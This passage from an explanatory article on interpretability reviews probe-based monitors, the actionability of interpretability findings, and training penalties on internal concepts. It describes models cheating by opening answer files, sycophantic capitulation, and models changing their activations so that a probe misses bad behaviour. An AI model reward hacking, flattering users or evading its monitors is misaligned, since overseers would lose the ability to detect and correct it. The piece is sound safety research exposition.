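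Another approach is to train the model to repair its own replies. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* uses a probe's scores as rewards during training, so that the model learns to make up fewer facts and to fix its reply when it does. The company reports fewer made-up facts and no unwanted side effects. The probe still worked as a monitor after training, and replies improved further when the system spent more computation on them.

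### From a finding to a tested action

Orgad and colleagues offer a way to compare such results. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions that serve some purpose outside interpretability. They measure this by concreteness, which is how precisely someone has specified the action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps. They say that many papers are not concrete enough. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

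For a live audit, the rule "withhold the reply and show a pharmacist's number if the score exceeds 0.80" is concrete because an engineer could build it, whereas "this probe could improve safety" is neither concrete nor validated. To validate the rule, the operator has to show that users are better off with it than without it. A high detection rate is not enough. In the regeneration example, the monitor caught 90% of the bad replies, but 29% of the replies users saw were still bad.

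Anthropic's cascade for weapons-related requests scores well on both scales because it has an exact rule for refusing, and the company measured the refusals and the computation on real traffic. The Jacobian lens is much less concrete, since it gives an investigator words to follow up but doesn't specify what to do about them. Obeso and colleagues tested a precise action, having a chatbot say "I don't know" after an alarm, and found that it lost too many correct answers. Basu and colleagues also specified their interventions in detail and found that they mostly failed. An operator can learn more from these clear failures than from a vague suggestion that nobody has tested.

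Orgad and colleagues also ask whether an intervention leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged and whether it works better than simpler methods. An operator could check both by randomly dividing flagged medical replies into two groups. For one group she would steer the model, and for the other she would regenerate the reply with a note in the prompt. Pharmacists who didn't know which method had been used would then rate all the new replies, including those whose originals had been fine.

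### Using the signal to train the model

All the actions so far deal with one reply at a time. If the same fault keeps appearing in the log, the operator can retrain the model to make it less often. Retraining takes far too long to help the user who got the flagged reply, but it could spare later users the problem.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by Goodfire in November, describes how to use internal signals in this way. Training normally minimises a single number, the task loss, which is lower when the model does the task better. The researchers add a penalty:

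total loss = task loss + *λ* × violation

The violation measures how far the model breaks a rule about its internal concepts, and *λ* sets how heavily that is penalised. One kind of rule limits what the model expresses. For example, a model might solve a maths puzzle honestly or cheat by opening a file with the answer. Either approach earns the full reward of 1. If a probe for cheating scores the honest attempt 0.05 and the dishonest one 0.90, and *λ* is 0.5, their rewards after the penalty are 0.975 and 0.55, so training favours the honest attempt.

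The researchers gave models puzzles like this, with an answer file and an instruction not to open it. According to Booth, models given ordinary training looked at the file almost every time, while those trained with the penalty almost never did. The effect carried over to chess, where models trained without the penalty on maths looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those trained with it. Booth notes that the models were only about 1/300th the size of the largest systems.

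#### Penalising what a model relies on

The other kind of rule limits what the model relies on. In one experiment, an image classifier had to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays. Every training image with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, so the classifier could succeed by detecting the drain. Its accuracy was only 33.3% on its worst group of test cases. Penalising its reliance on the drain raised this to roughly the level the same classifier reached with balanced training data (56.0%), and some versions scored higher.

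The most successful version in the language experiments measures reliance by multiplying how strongly a concept is present by how strongly it affects the output. Suppose a model's preference for a reply is 2 × helpfulness + 1.5 × agreement with the user. If a reply has an agreement value of 2, agreement contributes 3, and the penalty is the square of that, or 9. If training lowers the weight from 1.5 to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.2 and the penalty to 0.04. The model can still represent whether a reply agrees with the user, but agreement hardly affects which reply it prefers.

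Fel and colleagues used this method against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, told it that its answer was wrong, and counted how often it gave in. One training stage made the open model OLMo 3 much more sycophantic, although a language model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data. Removing 30,000 suspicious examples reduced sycophancy only slightly. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before that stage, and the model kept nearly all the stage's gains in ability. The method worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

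#### What happens to the monitor

A model can reduce a penalty from a probe by behaving better, or by changing its activations so that the same bad behaviour gets a lower score. The post *goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the common objection that training against a detector eventually ruins it, which is why some researchers call the practice "the most forbidden technique". Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about monitors that read text in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. A monitor that works well at the start of training may miss the cheating that remains at the end.

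Fel and colleagues found that the damage to the probe depends on how the penalty works. Training can adjust the model's activations directly to lower the probe's score, or it can use the score only as a reward, which makes high-scoring replies less likely without directly changing how the probe scores them. Both methods can suppress cheating, but the direct one badly degraded the original probe, while the reward method left it largely reliable.

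Even when the original probe gets worse, the information it detected often remains in the activations. In the sycophancy experiment, the original detector's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained probe separated the cases perfectly. In an image model, a method for removing a concept reduced the original probe's AUROC to 0.44 and a new linear probe's to 0.59 at one layer, while non-linear probes stayed above 0.98. The concept survived only in how activations combined, as in the example of the mismatch between patient and dose, which no weighted sum could detect.

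Retraining the probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which become harder to find as the behaviour becomes rarer or better hidden. An operator who trains on a probe's scores should therefore keep a separate monitor out of the training, and recheck every threshold afterwards. Hu and colleagues instead direct what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, although they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

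The ibuprofen mistake needs a rule that makes the chatbot rely on something, because it gave too little weight to the user's kidney disease. In an image experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a breed of dog by its tongue when the tongue was visible, and otherwise by its ears. A similar rule might require a chatbot to consider a user's illnesses whenever it recommends a drug, but the language experiments only trained models to do less of something.
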